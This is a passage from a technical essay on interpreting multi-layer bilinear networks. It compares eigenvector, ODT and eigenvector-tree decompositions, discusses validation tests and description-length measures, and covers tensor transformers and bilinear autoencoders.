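If each image has only one occupied quadrant, the separate and merged versions give the same result on every real image. The separate version has four equal eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors can be any mixture of the quadrants, while the merged version has a single eigenvector that covers all four. The merged version also needs one product instead of four, so a network trained to keep its weights small may well learn it.

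Pearce and colleagues suggest combining eigenvectors with other techniques, "potentially dictionary learning", which describes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries don't have to be perpendicular, so the dictionary could contain both slants of a 1. Pearce and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders, which usually learn from activations, but a weight-only version could learn from the eigenvectors of many output directions. The merged quadrants would still be hard to separate. If every score combined them the same way, the weights would contain no information about the four separate strokes, and only data could reveal them. Pearce and colleagues also propose studying which eigenvectors tend to be active together, which again requires data.

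Several scores considered together can sometimes determine the squares without the perpendicularity requirement. Suppose one score is (a·x)² + (b·x)² and another is (a·x)² + 2(b·x)². Each score alone could be written with many pairs of squares, but only a and b work for both. For a layer with 300 inputs and ten scores, the uniqueness condition of Usevich and colleagues covers up to 300 shared squares. But a bilinear layer with 300 products amounts to 600 squares, so the condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness for such a layer.

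Using products instead of squares makes descriptions shorter but more ambiguous. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of products an interaction matrix needs is the larger of its numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. A matrix with five of each needs ten squares but only five products. Each product combines a positive eigenvector with a negative one, and there are 120 ways to pair them.

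### Is a convention enough?

If interpretability should look for what matters to the model, as Dooms and colleagues argue, a canonical ordering by global importance is a reasonable basis for explanation. Any description needs a choice of coordinates. ODT chooses them by a stated rule that takes the whole network into account, and it identifies dimensions that we can remove. The ordinary SVD also depends on how we measure length, and people still find it useful.

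The opposing view is that a real feature should not depend on the choice of convention. Usevich and colleagues call identifiability critical for interpretability. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require a similarity measure to give the same score whether a mechanism is in one neuron or spread over many, and in one layer or several. They don't apply this standard to features, but if we did, most individual eigenfeatures would fail it.

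Which view is right depends on the claim being made.

| Claim | After a change of basis in the bond | In another network with the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The network computes x₁²x₂² | Still true | Still true |
| Its middle bond needs only one direction | Still true | May be false |
| x₁² is one of its features | May be false | May be false |
| Constant interactions dominate a core's norm | May be false | May be false |

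A convention is enough for compression, because the truncated SVHN network keeps its accuracy whatever features we use to describe it. But calling a particular edge detector the network's third most important feature describes ODT's convention as much as the network. To treat that detector as something the network itself uses, we would need evidence that it also appears under other reasonable conventions.

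## How can a proposed hierarchy be checked?

An untruncated decomposition reproduces the network's scores exactly, apart from rounding. Sparse autoencoders lack this advantage because they leave part of a network's activity unexplained. But matching scores are no evidence that a hierarchy is meaningful, since the decomposition of a network with random weights matches just as well.

Researchers have to shorten the decomposition before anyone can read it, so they need to check whether the short version still behaves like the network. Even if it does, its parts may not mean what their captions suggest, so the captions need checking too. The table shows which tests researchers have published.

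| Test | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after truncation | Yes, on MNIST | Yes, on SVHN |
| Agreement between training runs | Yes, on MNIST | None found |
| Recovery of a known answer | Yes, for one labelling rule | None found |
| Intervention on a feature | Yes, by changing the input | None found |
| Breakdown of single predictions | Yes, for two images | Yes, for one image |

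### Accuracy after truncation

Pearce and colleagues found that ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep a one-layer MNIST network within 1% of its full accuracy. Their follow-up paper reports drops of about 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors.

The evidence for several layers comes from the SVHN network. Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of its bond dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. If they cut every bond equally, about 77 of each bond's 256 dimensions remain in the first case and about 26 in the second.

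Some of this reduction would be possible in any network of the same shape, because the last bond never needs more than ten dimensions. If the 70% covers all four bonds, up to 24 percentage points of it could come from the last bond.

The loss behaves more strangely than the accuracy: it dips after about 90% of the dimensions are removed, then rises sharply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network may have a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail might destabilise the network, while removing all of it helps.

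Overconfidence could also explain the dip in loss. Suppose a network gets 85% of images right and always gives its chosen digit a probability of 99.9%, splitting the rest equally among the other nine. Its average loss is 1.37. If it gave the same choices a probability of 85%, its loss would be 0.75. Truncation may make the network less confident by shrinking its scores. To test this, researchers could divide the full network's scores by a single constant, chosen on separate images, and see whether the loss falls as far as it does in the dip.

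Truncation also can't confirm individual features, since accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of basis within a bond.

### Comparing the weights directly

Accuracy on test images can also miss changes that matter on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a decomposition may reconstruct a network's activations almost perfectly while using a different algorithm. Their tensor similarity offers a check that needs no images. For two one-layer scores xᵀAx and xᵀBx, the average product over standard normal inputs is

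2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B)

The similarity is this expression divided by the product of the square roots of the same expression for A with itself and for B with itself. In the earlier example, (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5. Dropping the −0.5 term gives a similarity of 0.994 to the original.

For deeper networks, the truncation error bound already implies a minimum similarity. If the unfolded tensor changes by at most a fraction ε of its norm, the cosine between the old and new tensors is at least √(1 − ε²). For an error of 10%, that minimum is about 0.995. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present their measure as a way to verify faithfulness, but their experiments compare training checkpoints, not networks with their truncated versions.

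### Do separate training runs agree?

If a feature appears with only one random seed, the task probably doesn't require it. Pearce and colleagues trained one-layer MNIST networks five times at each size and compared eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and similarity tended to be higher in larger networks.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead matched each eigenvector to its most similar counterpart, regardless of rank. For networks of the same size, the top five or so positive eigenvectors per digit matched with a similarity of around 0.9. This method makes agreement look somewhat better than comparing eigenvectors of equal rank does.

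A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and one of 0.9 to 26 degrees. This is strong agreement for images with hundreds of pixels, though the features are not identical. Features from networks only 30 dimensions wide had cosines of 0.5 to 0.6 with those from networks 300 dimensions wide, and Pearce and colleagues note that such features can still look alike. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so visual resemblance is a lenient test.

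Comparing runs is harder with several layers because the coordinates of a middle bond, unlike the pixels and digit scores, don't mean the same thing in every run. Researchers can instead compare features as functions of the image. In a two-layer network, every middle feature is a quadratic function of the pixels, so they could compare the interaction matrices of two features in pixel coordinates. For deeper features, they could use tensor similarity, although different hierarchies that compute the same function can still get a low score.

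### Recovering a known labelling rule

The best way to check an interpretation is to test the method on a network whose correct explanation is already known. The earlier task of matching images to a handwritten 1 or its complement is one example, and Pearce and colleagues recovered the target from the weights alone. Previous solvers of this public challenge combined several methods and needed both the dataset and a hint.

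The original challenge network is not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained their own network on the same rule. The rule also suits squared overlaps unusually well. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The test shows that the method can find a rule made of one direction and a threshold, but the test involves no intermediate features.

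### Changing predictions with masks

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to build masks, patterns that push the network towards a chosen digit when added to an image. Adding the eigenvector itself could activate similar eigenvectors for other digits, so they took the ten strongest positive eigenvectors and computed, for each eigenvector vᵢ, a mask mᵢ that has an overlap of 1 with vᵢ and 0 with the other nine. They computed the masks from the weights alone, without running the network.

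Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and more images were misclassified as 3s. The effect appeared even though the network had been trained with noise. In a network trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues exploited the overfitting they had seen in the eigenvectors by placing the mask only on edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images.

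This is causal evidence that the directions affect the output. It is weaker evidence of what they mean, since the mask for a 3 doesn't look like a 3. Shuffling destroys all spatial structure, so masks made from low-ranked eigenvectors would be a tougher comparison.

### Explaining single predictions

The eigenvector terms add up to the score, so a researcher can list what each one contributes for a given image. Pearce and colleagues did this for two images in a one-layer network. A badly drawn 5 produced similar positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the network chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors for 5 were the least active. A 2 with a flat top and a steep stroke activated the main eigenvector for 7 more strongly than those for 2, so the network misclassified it.

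The only example that spans several layers is the 3 that resembles a 9, from Dooms and colleagues. They traced features linearly through the lower layers, so the terms need not add up to the true scores.

Exact contributions always add up, whether or not the features are meaningful. To test an explanation, a researcher would have to predict something new from it. For example, if the network mistook the 2 for a 7 because of the flat top, then curving that stroke should correct the answer.

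### The choice of output direction matters too

The result of a check can depend on where the output directions come from. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, on one bilinear layer of a 16-layer language model. They then measured how well two eigenvectors approximated each autoencoder feature. With longer training, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

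In an eigenvector tree, a poor set of directions near the output could likewise make the lower layers look more complicated than they are.

### The missing tests for several layers

No published study appears to have compared multi-layer hierarchies across seeds, changed an intermediate feature to test its supposed role, or recovered a hierarchy that researchers had planted. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* omits a table comparing interpretability methods because the existing studies analyse different objects.

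Pearce and colleagues suggest that, in the two-layer MNIST network, vague 6 shapes lower the score for 6 on digits that merely resemble a 6. A researcher could test this by deleting those shapes from the tree and recomputing the scores. If the hypothesis is right, the score for 6 should rise more on lookalikes than on other digits.

A planted hierarchy would be more informative because the correct answer would be known. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) is a precedent. It introduces a method for splitting a network's parameters into simple components and tests it on toy networks with known mechanisms, including some spread across layers.

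### An experiment with a planted hierarchy

The following design would test both ODT and the eigenvector tree:

1. Draw eight inputs from a standard normal distribution, and define four features: a₁ = x₁x₂, a₂ = 1.5x₃x₄, a₃ = 2x₅x₆ and a₄ = 2.5x₇x₈.
2. Use the six products of two different features (a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and so on) as targets.
3. Apply a fixed random rotation to the inputs before the network receives them, so that single coordinates don't reveal the features.
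4. Train two-layer bilinear networks without constant inputs to predict the targets, using squared error and 32 products per layer. Train 20 seeds with a middle bond of 4 dimensions and 20 with one of 32. Keep the runs that explain at least 99.9% of the variance.
5. Apply ODT and keep the top four features of the middle bond. Undo the rotation, write each feature as an 8 × 8 interaction matrix, and match it to a planted feature by cosine similarity, ignoring sign.
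6. Delete the recovered features one at a time. Removing a₁ should set the three targets that contain it to zero and leave the other three unchanged.

A single product such as x₁x₂x₃x₄ can be split into pairs in three ways, but sharing features between targets removes this ambiguity. The six targets vary in four independent ways, so a four-dimensional bond can't carry anything that doesn't affect them. Doubling x₁ and halving x₂ leaves every target unchanged, so it must also leave the bond unchanged, and the same is true of the other three pairs. The only quadratic functions with this property are combinations of the four planted features.

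With four dimensions, ODT should return the planted features from any network that solves the task exactly. The singular values should be 0.88 for a₁, 1.26 for a₂, 1.54 for a₃ and 1.68 for a₄. This test mainly checks the code and the training. If all four features had the same scale, their singular values would be equal, and ODT should find the right four-dimensional space but an arbitrary set of features within it.

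The wider bond is a stricter test, because there a network could also use other pairings, such as x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. If ODT fails here, either the method missed the planted features or the network never learned them. To tell which, researchers could write the planted solution into a network by hand, scramble its bond with a random invertible matrix and run ODT on the result. They should also score random rotations of the four recovered features, to see how much of the match comes from finding the right space rather than the right features.

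The eigenvector tree needs a different score because it represents each product as a difference of two squares. For a₁a₂, the two main second-layer eigenvectors are mixtures of a₁ and a₂. The spaces spanned by the main eigenvectors for a₁a₂ and a₁a₃ have only a₁ in common, so researchers could look for the planted features in these overlaps.

### Description length as a measure of explanation

Most networks have no planted answer, so researchers also need a way to compare explanations without knowing the right one. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the shortest faithful explanation. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and require an explanation for each box as well as for the whole.

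One test of faithfulness checks each component separately. Someone must be able to rebuild what a component computes from its explanation alone, within a chosen tolerance. This is stricter than matching the network's final scores, because a different mechanism could produce the same scores. Researchers also choose how to measure the error. They could use natural images, or deliberately altered ones to test causal claims.

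The whole network needs its own check, because small errors in the components can grow quickly in bilinear networks. Gauderis and colleagues argue that faithful components guarantee faithful behaviour overall, which is true if every component is exact. But if each of three layers (without constant inputs) produces outputs 5% too large, the second layer squares the first layer's error factor and multiplies it by its own, giving 1.05³. The third layer does the same to that result, so the final score is too large by a factor of 1.05⁷, or about 41%.

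For complexity, they count the bits needed to write everything down:

description length = wiring + components + interpretation

The length of an explanation can be measured by adding the lengths needed to describe its wiring (the diagram), its components (the weights in the diagram's boxes) and its interpretation (the translation of those boxes into human terms). Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation.

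Their worked example is a linear classifier that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. Written as a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared intermediate box takes 1,824 bits, because it saves more bits on weights than the extra boxes and wires add. Removing an unnecessary connection from that box to the colour output reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

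Breaking a network into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds wiring. The parsimony criterion covers the remaining trade-off, between a compact network and one that people can interpret. By definition, a compressed version has a shorter total description exactly when it saves more bits on wiring and components than it adds to the interpretation.

### Applying it to the two hierarchies

We can use the same measure to estimate the size of the wiring and components for a bilinear network with ten digits and 300 dimensions per bond. The estimates leave out the embedding from pixels, which is the same in each case.

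| Description | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.9 million bits | 4.3 million bits |
| Full eigenvector tree | 2.2 billion bits | 660 billion bits |
| Tree with ten children per node | 2.5 million bits | 25 million bits |
| Shared basis with ten features per bond | 33,000 bits | 37,000 bits |

The full tree has simple parts but far too many of them. Even with ten children per node, the two-layer tree is barely shorter than the original weights, and the three-layer tree is almost six times longer. Most of the length comes from the 300 numbers in each leaf.

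The shared basis looks much better, but lengths are only comparable between equally faithful descriptions, and nobody has shown that ten features per bond are enough. The number of features greatly affects the length. With 77 features in each bond, the SVHN network's embedding and interaction matrices contain about 584,000 distinct numbers, only 11% fewer than the original weights. With 26, they contain about 50,000, 13 times fewer than the original weights. Storing the 77-feature version as smaller W and V matrices would save more space, but a reader would no longer see the interactions between features directly.

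Splitting a sparse core into separate products saves bits only if fewer than one in nine of its distinct weights are nonzero. Each product needs its own box, two input wires and one output wire, which together with its weight take 72 bits, compared with 8 bits for an entry in a full matrix. A core with 26 features would meet the one-in-nine threshold if its only nonzero weights were those involving the constant input, since they make up just 27 of the 378 distinct weights in each interaction matrix.

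### What the framework assumes about people

The bit counts for wiring and components don't measure whether a person can understand the result. In the two-layer example, the shared basis saves about 2.9 million bits compared with the original weights. At 8 bits per character, the parsimony criterion would allow the interpretation to grow by about 360,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A reader might not think such a long interpretation explains the network well.

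Gauderis and colleagues connect compression to human understanding through a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned real regularities. None of their formal results assume this conjecture. Their guarantee that compression gives more concise explanations requires a code that always assigns shorter lengths to networks that are easier to interpret. The proof doesn't provide such a code or show that rank and sparsity are good substitutes for one.

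They also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into small parts whose number grows polynomially with the size of the problem. That could still mean thousands of parts, and the theorem doesn't show that a trained network's layers follow such a split.

To test how well people can describe eigenfeatures in words, researchers could have one person write a caption for each, such as "top stroke of a 5", and another draw the image from the caption alone. They would then replace the eigenfeatures with the drawings and measure the network's accuracy to see how much of the computation the captions capture. Gauderis and colleagues leave describing and validating components to future work, and neither multi-layer study includes such a test.

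## What does composition add to analysing one layer at a time?

Composition can show that later layers don't use a direction, or that a whole layer mostly adds its inputs together. Analysing one layer at a time misses both, but it works on networks that nobody yet knows how to compose, including language models.

### Both approaches on the SVHN network

Dooms and colleagues compared the two approaches on their three-layer SVHN network by applying SVD to each core separately and ODT to the network as a whole. The table shows roughly how many of each bond's 256 dimensions carry most of the weight under each method.

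| Bond | Effective dimension by SVD of each layer | Effective dimension by ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the cores is low-rank by the SVD measure. This is a weak finding, because an untrained bilinear layer would give a similar result. With random weights, its 256 interaction matrices would be similar in magnitude and barely overlap, so nearly all of them would count towards the measured rank.

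SVD's mistake is clearest at bond 4, where it counts 229 directions although at most ten can affect the ten digit scores. A one-layer analysis can easily avoid this mistake by multiplying the unembedding into the last core, as the MNIST studies do. This fix does not work at bonds 1 to 3, because the importance of a direction there depends on what later layers multiply it by.

Layerwise SVD is more useful when there are no later layers. Pearce and colleagues applied it to a one-layer MNIST network to find patterns that several digits share. The most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The second depended on which way the top stroke runs. They found these patterns about as easy to interpret as the eigenvectors for individual digits, and expect the method to help more when there are many classes.

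### Why the constant input dominates

Dooms and colleagues label their effective dimensions "L2" but don't print a formula. A common choice is

(Σ s²)² / Σ s⁴

where the sums run over the singular values s of a bond. If n directions have equal size and the rest are zero, this gives n. Pearce and colleagues use a similar count for eigenvalues, but without the extra squaring: (Σ |λ|)² / Σ λ². The two versions differ widely when there is a long tail. For one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the first gives 4 and the second about 60.

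ODT's values for the first two bonds are small mainly because of the constant input. The unfolded tree has eight leaves, and a linear term such as 3x₁ uses the image at one leaf and the constant at the other seven. Since each core treats its two inputs alike, the term spreads evenly over the eight positions, and the constant carries seven-eighths of the squared weight at any one leaf. The first formula then gives at most 1.3, however many image features the network uses.

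Dooms and colleagues take a value below 2 as a sign that the model is fully linear, and note that the first two layers almost meet this condition. But the value at bond 1 can be below 2 even if the network multiplies. Suppose the first two layers only add and the third only multiplies, which is roughly what the SVHN network seems to do. Each term then uses the image at two leaves. If the network has 14 image features of equal size, the first formula gives these predictions.

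| | Bond 1 | Bond 2 | Bond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the bond in the unfolded tree | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Copies that carry the constant in each term | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant's share of the squared weight | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Predicted effective dimension | 1.8 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Measured effective dimension | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

The predictions for bonds 1 and 2 are close to the measured values. Bond 3 is a weak test because the figure of 14 comes from the same network. The second formula would predict 7.5 and 11.2 for bonds 1 and 2, so Dooms and colleagues probably used the first formula. The match supports the picture of a linear map followed by one layer of products, though other networks could produce the same three numbers.

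Dooms and colleagues get the figure of 14 when they leave out the constant. They report it for all layers, but it can't hold at bond 4, where the limit is ten. If the lower layers only add, they pass on the same features, so the number should stay the same from one bond to the next.

Dooms and colleagues believe that 14 reflects the dataset's intrinsic dimensionality, meaning the number of independent ways the images vary. It might instead reflect the task of telling ten digits apart. Training the same network to label the digits in the same images as odd or even would help separate these explanations. If the number fell well below 14, the task would be the more likely cause.

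Comparing the SVD values with 14 is also fairer than comparing them with 2.1 or 3.3, which are low partly because the constant appears at so many leaves. On that comparison, composition reduces the effective dimension of the first three bonds by a factor of about 6 to 12, which is still a large reduction that SVD on the separate layers did not reveal.

### One layer at a time in language models

The one-layer method has produced its best results in language models. There, Pearce and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output and use its features as output directions. A second autoencoder, trained on the layer's input, helps them label the eigenvectors.

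The negation circuit described earlier came from applying this method to a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters. Each autoencoder represents 512 dimensions with about 2,000 features, of which only 30 are active at a time.

The feature examined earlier, which Pearce and colleagues call "not-good", has a counterpart in the same layer. This "not-bad" feature is active on the same kinds of word but makes negative words more likely to come next. The two features write to almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. In effect, the model has one axis for negated sentiment, which the autoencoder represents as two features.

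The correlations of 0.66 and 0.76 given earlier mean that two eigenvectors account for about 44% of the not-good feature's variation overall and 58% when it is active. This is a good result for two of 512 squared terms, but much of the feature's behaviour remains unexplained.

Pearce and colleagues also report wider, less selective results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each of three models, with 6, 12 and 16 layers. A single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. Features with low activations generally had the weakest correlations.

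These averages include only inputs where the feature is active, so they measure how well an eigenvector predicts the strength of a feature that is already on, which is easier than predicting when it turns on. Pearce and colleagues excluded the other inputs because noise dominates the small values there, and correlations on those inputs are generally lower.

### What the one-layer method leaves out

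The autoencoders make the method depend on data. The earlier comparison of training times showed that they also affect how simple the layer appears. In the less-trained autoencoders, the features fell into two groups, and two eigenvectors approximated one group well and the other badly. This split disappeared with longer training, so it came from the autoencoders rather than the layer. A researcher who stopped training early might have concluded that the layer computes two different kinds of feature.

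The method also doesn't explain where a layer's input features come from. In the negation circuit, it shows how a negation feature and a sentiment feature combine, but not how the model detected the sentiment. The circuit is active on the word "not", before the model has processed the next word, so the sentiment must come at least partly from earlier words, through attention and the layers below.

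A researcher could repeat the analysis one layer down, using the input features as the new output directions. But each step is approximate, and the errors build up. As a rough guide, if three successive steps each had a correlation of 0.65, with independent errors and linear relationships, the correlation across all three would be 0.65³, or about 0.27. An exact composition of the weights would avoid this buildup of errors.

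### What prevents composition in a transformer

The methods for composing bilinear layers work because a stack of these layers is a polynomial. Most language models are transformers, which also contain attention, residual connections and normalisation.

Attention moves information between words. The model computes a score for each pair of words, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. Softmax is not a polynomial. A "tensor transformer" replaces softmax attention with bilinear attention, which computes two scores for each pair of words and multiplies them.

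Bilinear attention makes the model a polynomial, but its degree is very high. Each attention score multiplies two word vectors, and bilinear attention multiplies two scores, which gives degree four. Multiplying by the information that attention moves raises this to five, and the bilinear layer that follows doubles it to ten. Twelve such blocks can reach degree 10¹², compared with 4,096 for twelve bilinear layers alone. The polynomial's terms also mix different words, so their number grows with the length of the text.

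Residual connections create the running total described earlier, so every layer receives the sum of everything computed before it. Two bilinear layers with residual connections can already combine the original input x and the first layer's output B₁ in five ways:

x, B₁(x, x), B₂(x, x), B₂(x, B₁), B₂(B₁, B₁)

Even without attention, three layers give 20 kinds of term and six give about 359 million. A shared-basis hierarchy avoids the need to list them, because the constant input lets a core pass its input through unchanged. However, every core would then contain a large linear part by design, so finding with ODT that constant interactions dominate, as they do in the SVHN network, would reveal much less about what the model had learned.

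Normalising by length isn't a polynomial operation either. This matters little for a bilinear layer on its own. If the layer has no constant input, halving its input divides every output by four, so the output keeps its direction. A residual connection adds the layer's output to an input that hasn't been normalised, so the balance between them varies from one input to the next. χ-nets avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed average after training.

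### Tensor transformers in 2026

Riggs trained 500-million-parameter models for *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, covering every combination of bilinear or standard gated layers with bilinear or softmax attention. The choice of layer made almost no difference to how much training the models needed. Switching from softmax to bilinear attention slightly increased the training needed and gave the model about 10% more parameters.

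In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers), the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the borrowed training code was too closely tuned to softmax attention at that size. Without a wider search over training settings, it is hard to tell whether tensor transformers really improve with scale.

These models are not pure polynomials either. In the comments, Riggs says the main normalisation step can be treated as part of a tensor network, but he leaves the explanation to a forthcoming resource. The models also normalise the vectors that attention compares, and he acknowledges that this step falls outside the tensor network.

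Another commenter says that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran similar experiments in 2022 but did not publish them. As Riggs understands it, Redwood split ordinary networks into terms of different degree. He expects this approach to fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

Interpreting the models has proved harder than training them. Riggs says he can't yet interpret a tensor transformer even at the size of GPT-2 small, and that toy algorithmic tasks are still difficult. Researchers still lack a way to find readable structure across layers with attention between them. Storage is not the obstacle, at least for the bilinear layers, since a full core at GPT-2 small's width of 768 would take up about 1.8 gigabytes.

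Researchers may be able to convert existing models into bilinear ones instead of training them from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the gated layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training with the function kept. They tried only one schedule and expect longer training to narrow the gap. The converted layers can be analysed one at a time, but the model still has ordinary attention and normalisation, which prevent full composition.

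### Quadratic features from bilinear autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity with directions, but some concepts may not fit along a single direction. The months of the year, for example, might form a circle, which takes at least two dimensions to represent. An ordinary autoencoder may break that circle into many separate features.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use quadratic features instead. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, feature i has the value

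zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

Each Wᵢ is symmetric, like an interaction matrix, so its eigenvectors show which directions the feature uses. Two squared overlaps are enough to describe a circle.

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct x, whereas a bilinear autoencoder learns to reconstruct xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of x, as a weighted sum of the Wᵢ. Dooms and colleagues tested three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters.

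| Version | What a feature can be | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One squared overlap | Highest |
| Composite | A combination of a few terms from a shared pool | Middle |
| Quadratic | Any combination of terms from the pool | Lowest |

The order held in every layer tested (every second layer of the model). The order alone is unsurprising, because a more flexible feature should reconstruct at least as well. The more informative result is that the composite version clearly beat the atomic one even though it could use only 0.1% of the possible links between features and terms, about 16 per feature on average.

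Five dimensions capture most composite features well, while features in the quadratic version use many more. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-rank structure doesn't emerge here unless the autoencoder requires it. But in the SVHN network, low rank appeared without that requirement.

Their examples include a feature that separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next. They selected most of their examples, but an earlier workshop paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, gives a rough idea of how common such structure is. It inspected about 50 candidate groups of features and found some nonlinear structure in roughly half, although most concepts seemed to be linear. It chose those candidates because their features interacted strongly, so the proportion among all features could be lower.

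The 2026 paper also compares autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the spaces they span agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. As with ODT, the space is more reliable than the features chosen to describe it. Dooms and colleagues suggest choosing the easiest description to interpret among those that reconstruct equally well. They haven't yet tested whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected, which they list as the most promising next step.

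### Can bilinear autoencoders be chained across layers?

Bilinear autoencoders "compose" in the narrow sense that the sum of two quadratic features is another quadratic feature, whose matrix is the sum of their matrices. This lets researchers combine or compare features within one layer without running any data, but it doesn't explain how those features produce the next layer's features. The workshop paper lists connecting autoencoders across layers as future work. The 2026 paper studies layers separately, and no published study appears to have connected autoencoders across layers.

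In a network of bilinear layers, the connection would be simple in principle. Suppose an autoencoder gives xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ for a layer's input x. If Qₐ is the interaction matrix for the layer's output yₐ, then

yₐ = xᵀQₐx = tr(Qₐxxᵀ) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ tr(QₐWᵢ)

where tr is the trace. The layer's output is now a weighted sum of the features, with weights that depend only on the two sets of matrices. A second autoencoder, trained on y, has features that are quadratic in y and therefore consist of products zᵢzⱼ. This is a shared-basis hierarchy in which data determine the features and the network's weights determine how they interact.

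This hierarchy would be approximate, since each autoencoder has some reconstruction error. With the 8,192 features used for Qwen, each feature in the next layer would also have about 34 million possible interactions, so the hierarchy would be readable only if nearly all of them were negligible.

Residual connections would cause another difficulty. They pass on a copy of x, which the features can't reproduce because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x. Appending a constant 1 to x would solve this by including x itself among the products. None of this applies directly to Qwen, because its own layers are not bilinear.

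### When to use each approach

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One bilinear layer with labelled outputs | Eigenvectors | There is nothing to compose |
| Several bilinear layers, to find out which directions the network needs | ODT | A direction's importance depends on later layers |
| Two bilinear layers and one score, to find out which input patterns multiply each other | Eigenvector tree | It shows these products explicitly and is still small enough to prune |
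| One feature in a transformer with bilinear layers | Sparse autoencoder and eigenvectors | Full composition isn't yet practical |
| A model without bilinear layers, to find out what it represents | Bilinear autoencoder | It needs only the model's activations |

For a stack of bilinear layers, running ODT first makes sense even if the goal is a one-layer analysis, because it shows whether the lower layers can be merged safely. If they mostly add their inputs, a researcher can merge them into a single linear map and analyse the remaining layer with eigenvectors. This approach produced the digit images for the SVHN network. If the lower layers multiply their inputs, merging them would discard the products the researcher wants to understand.

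The choice also depends on whether researchers want a guarantee. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could prove limits on a layer's output by measuring how much weight a circuit leaves out. Such a limit holds only while the layer's inputs stay within a known range. To guarantee something about the model's final answer, researchers would have to track that range through every layer, which requires some form of composition.
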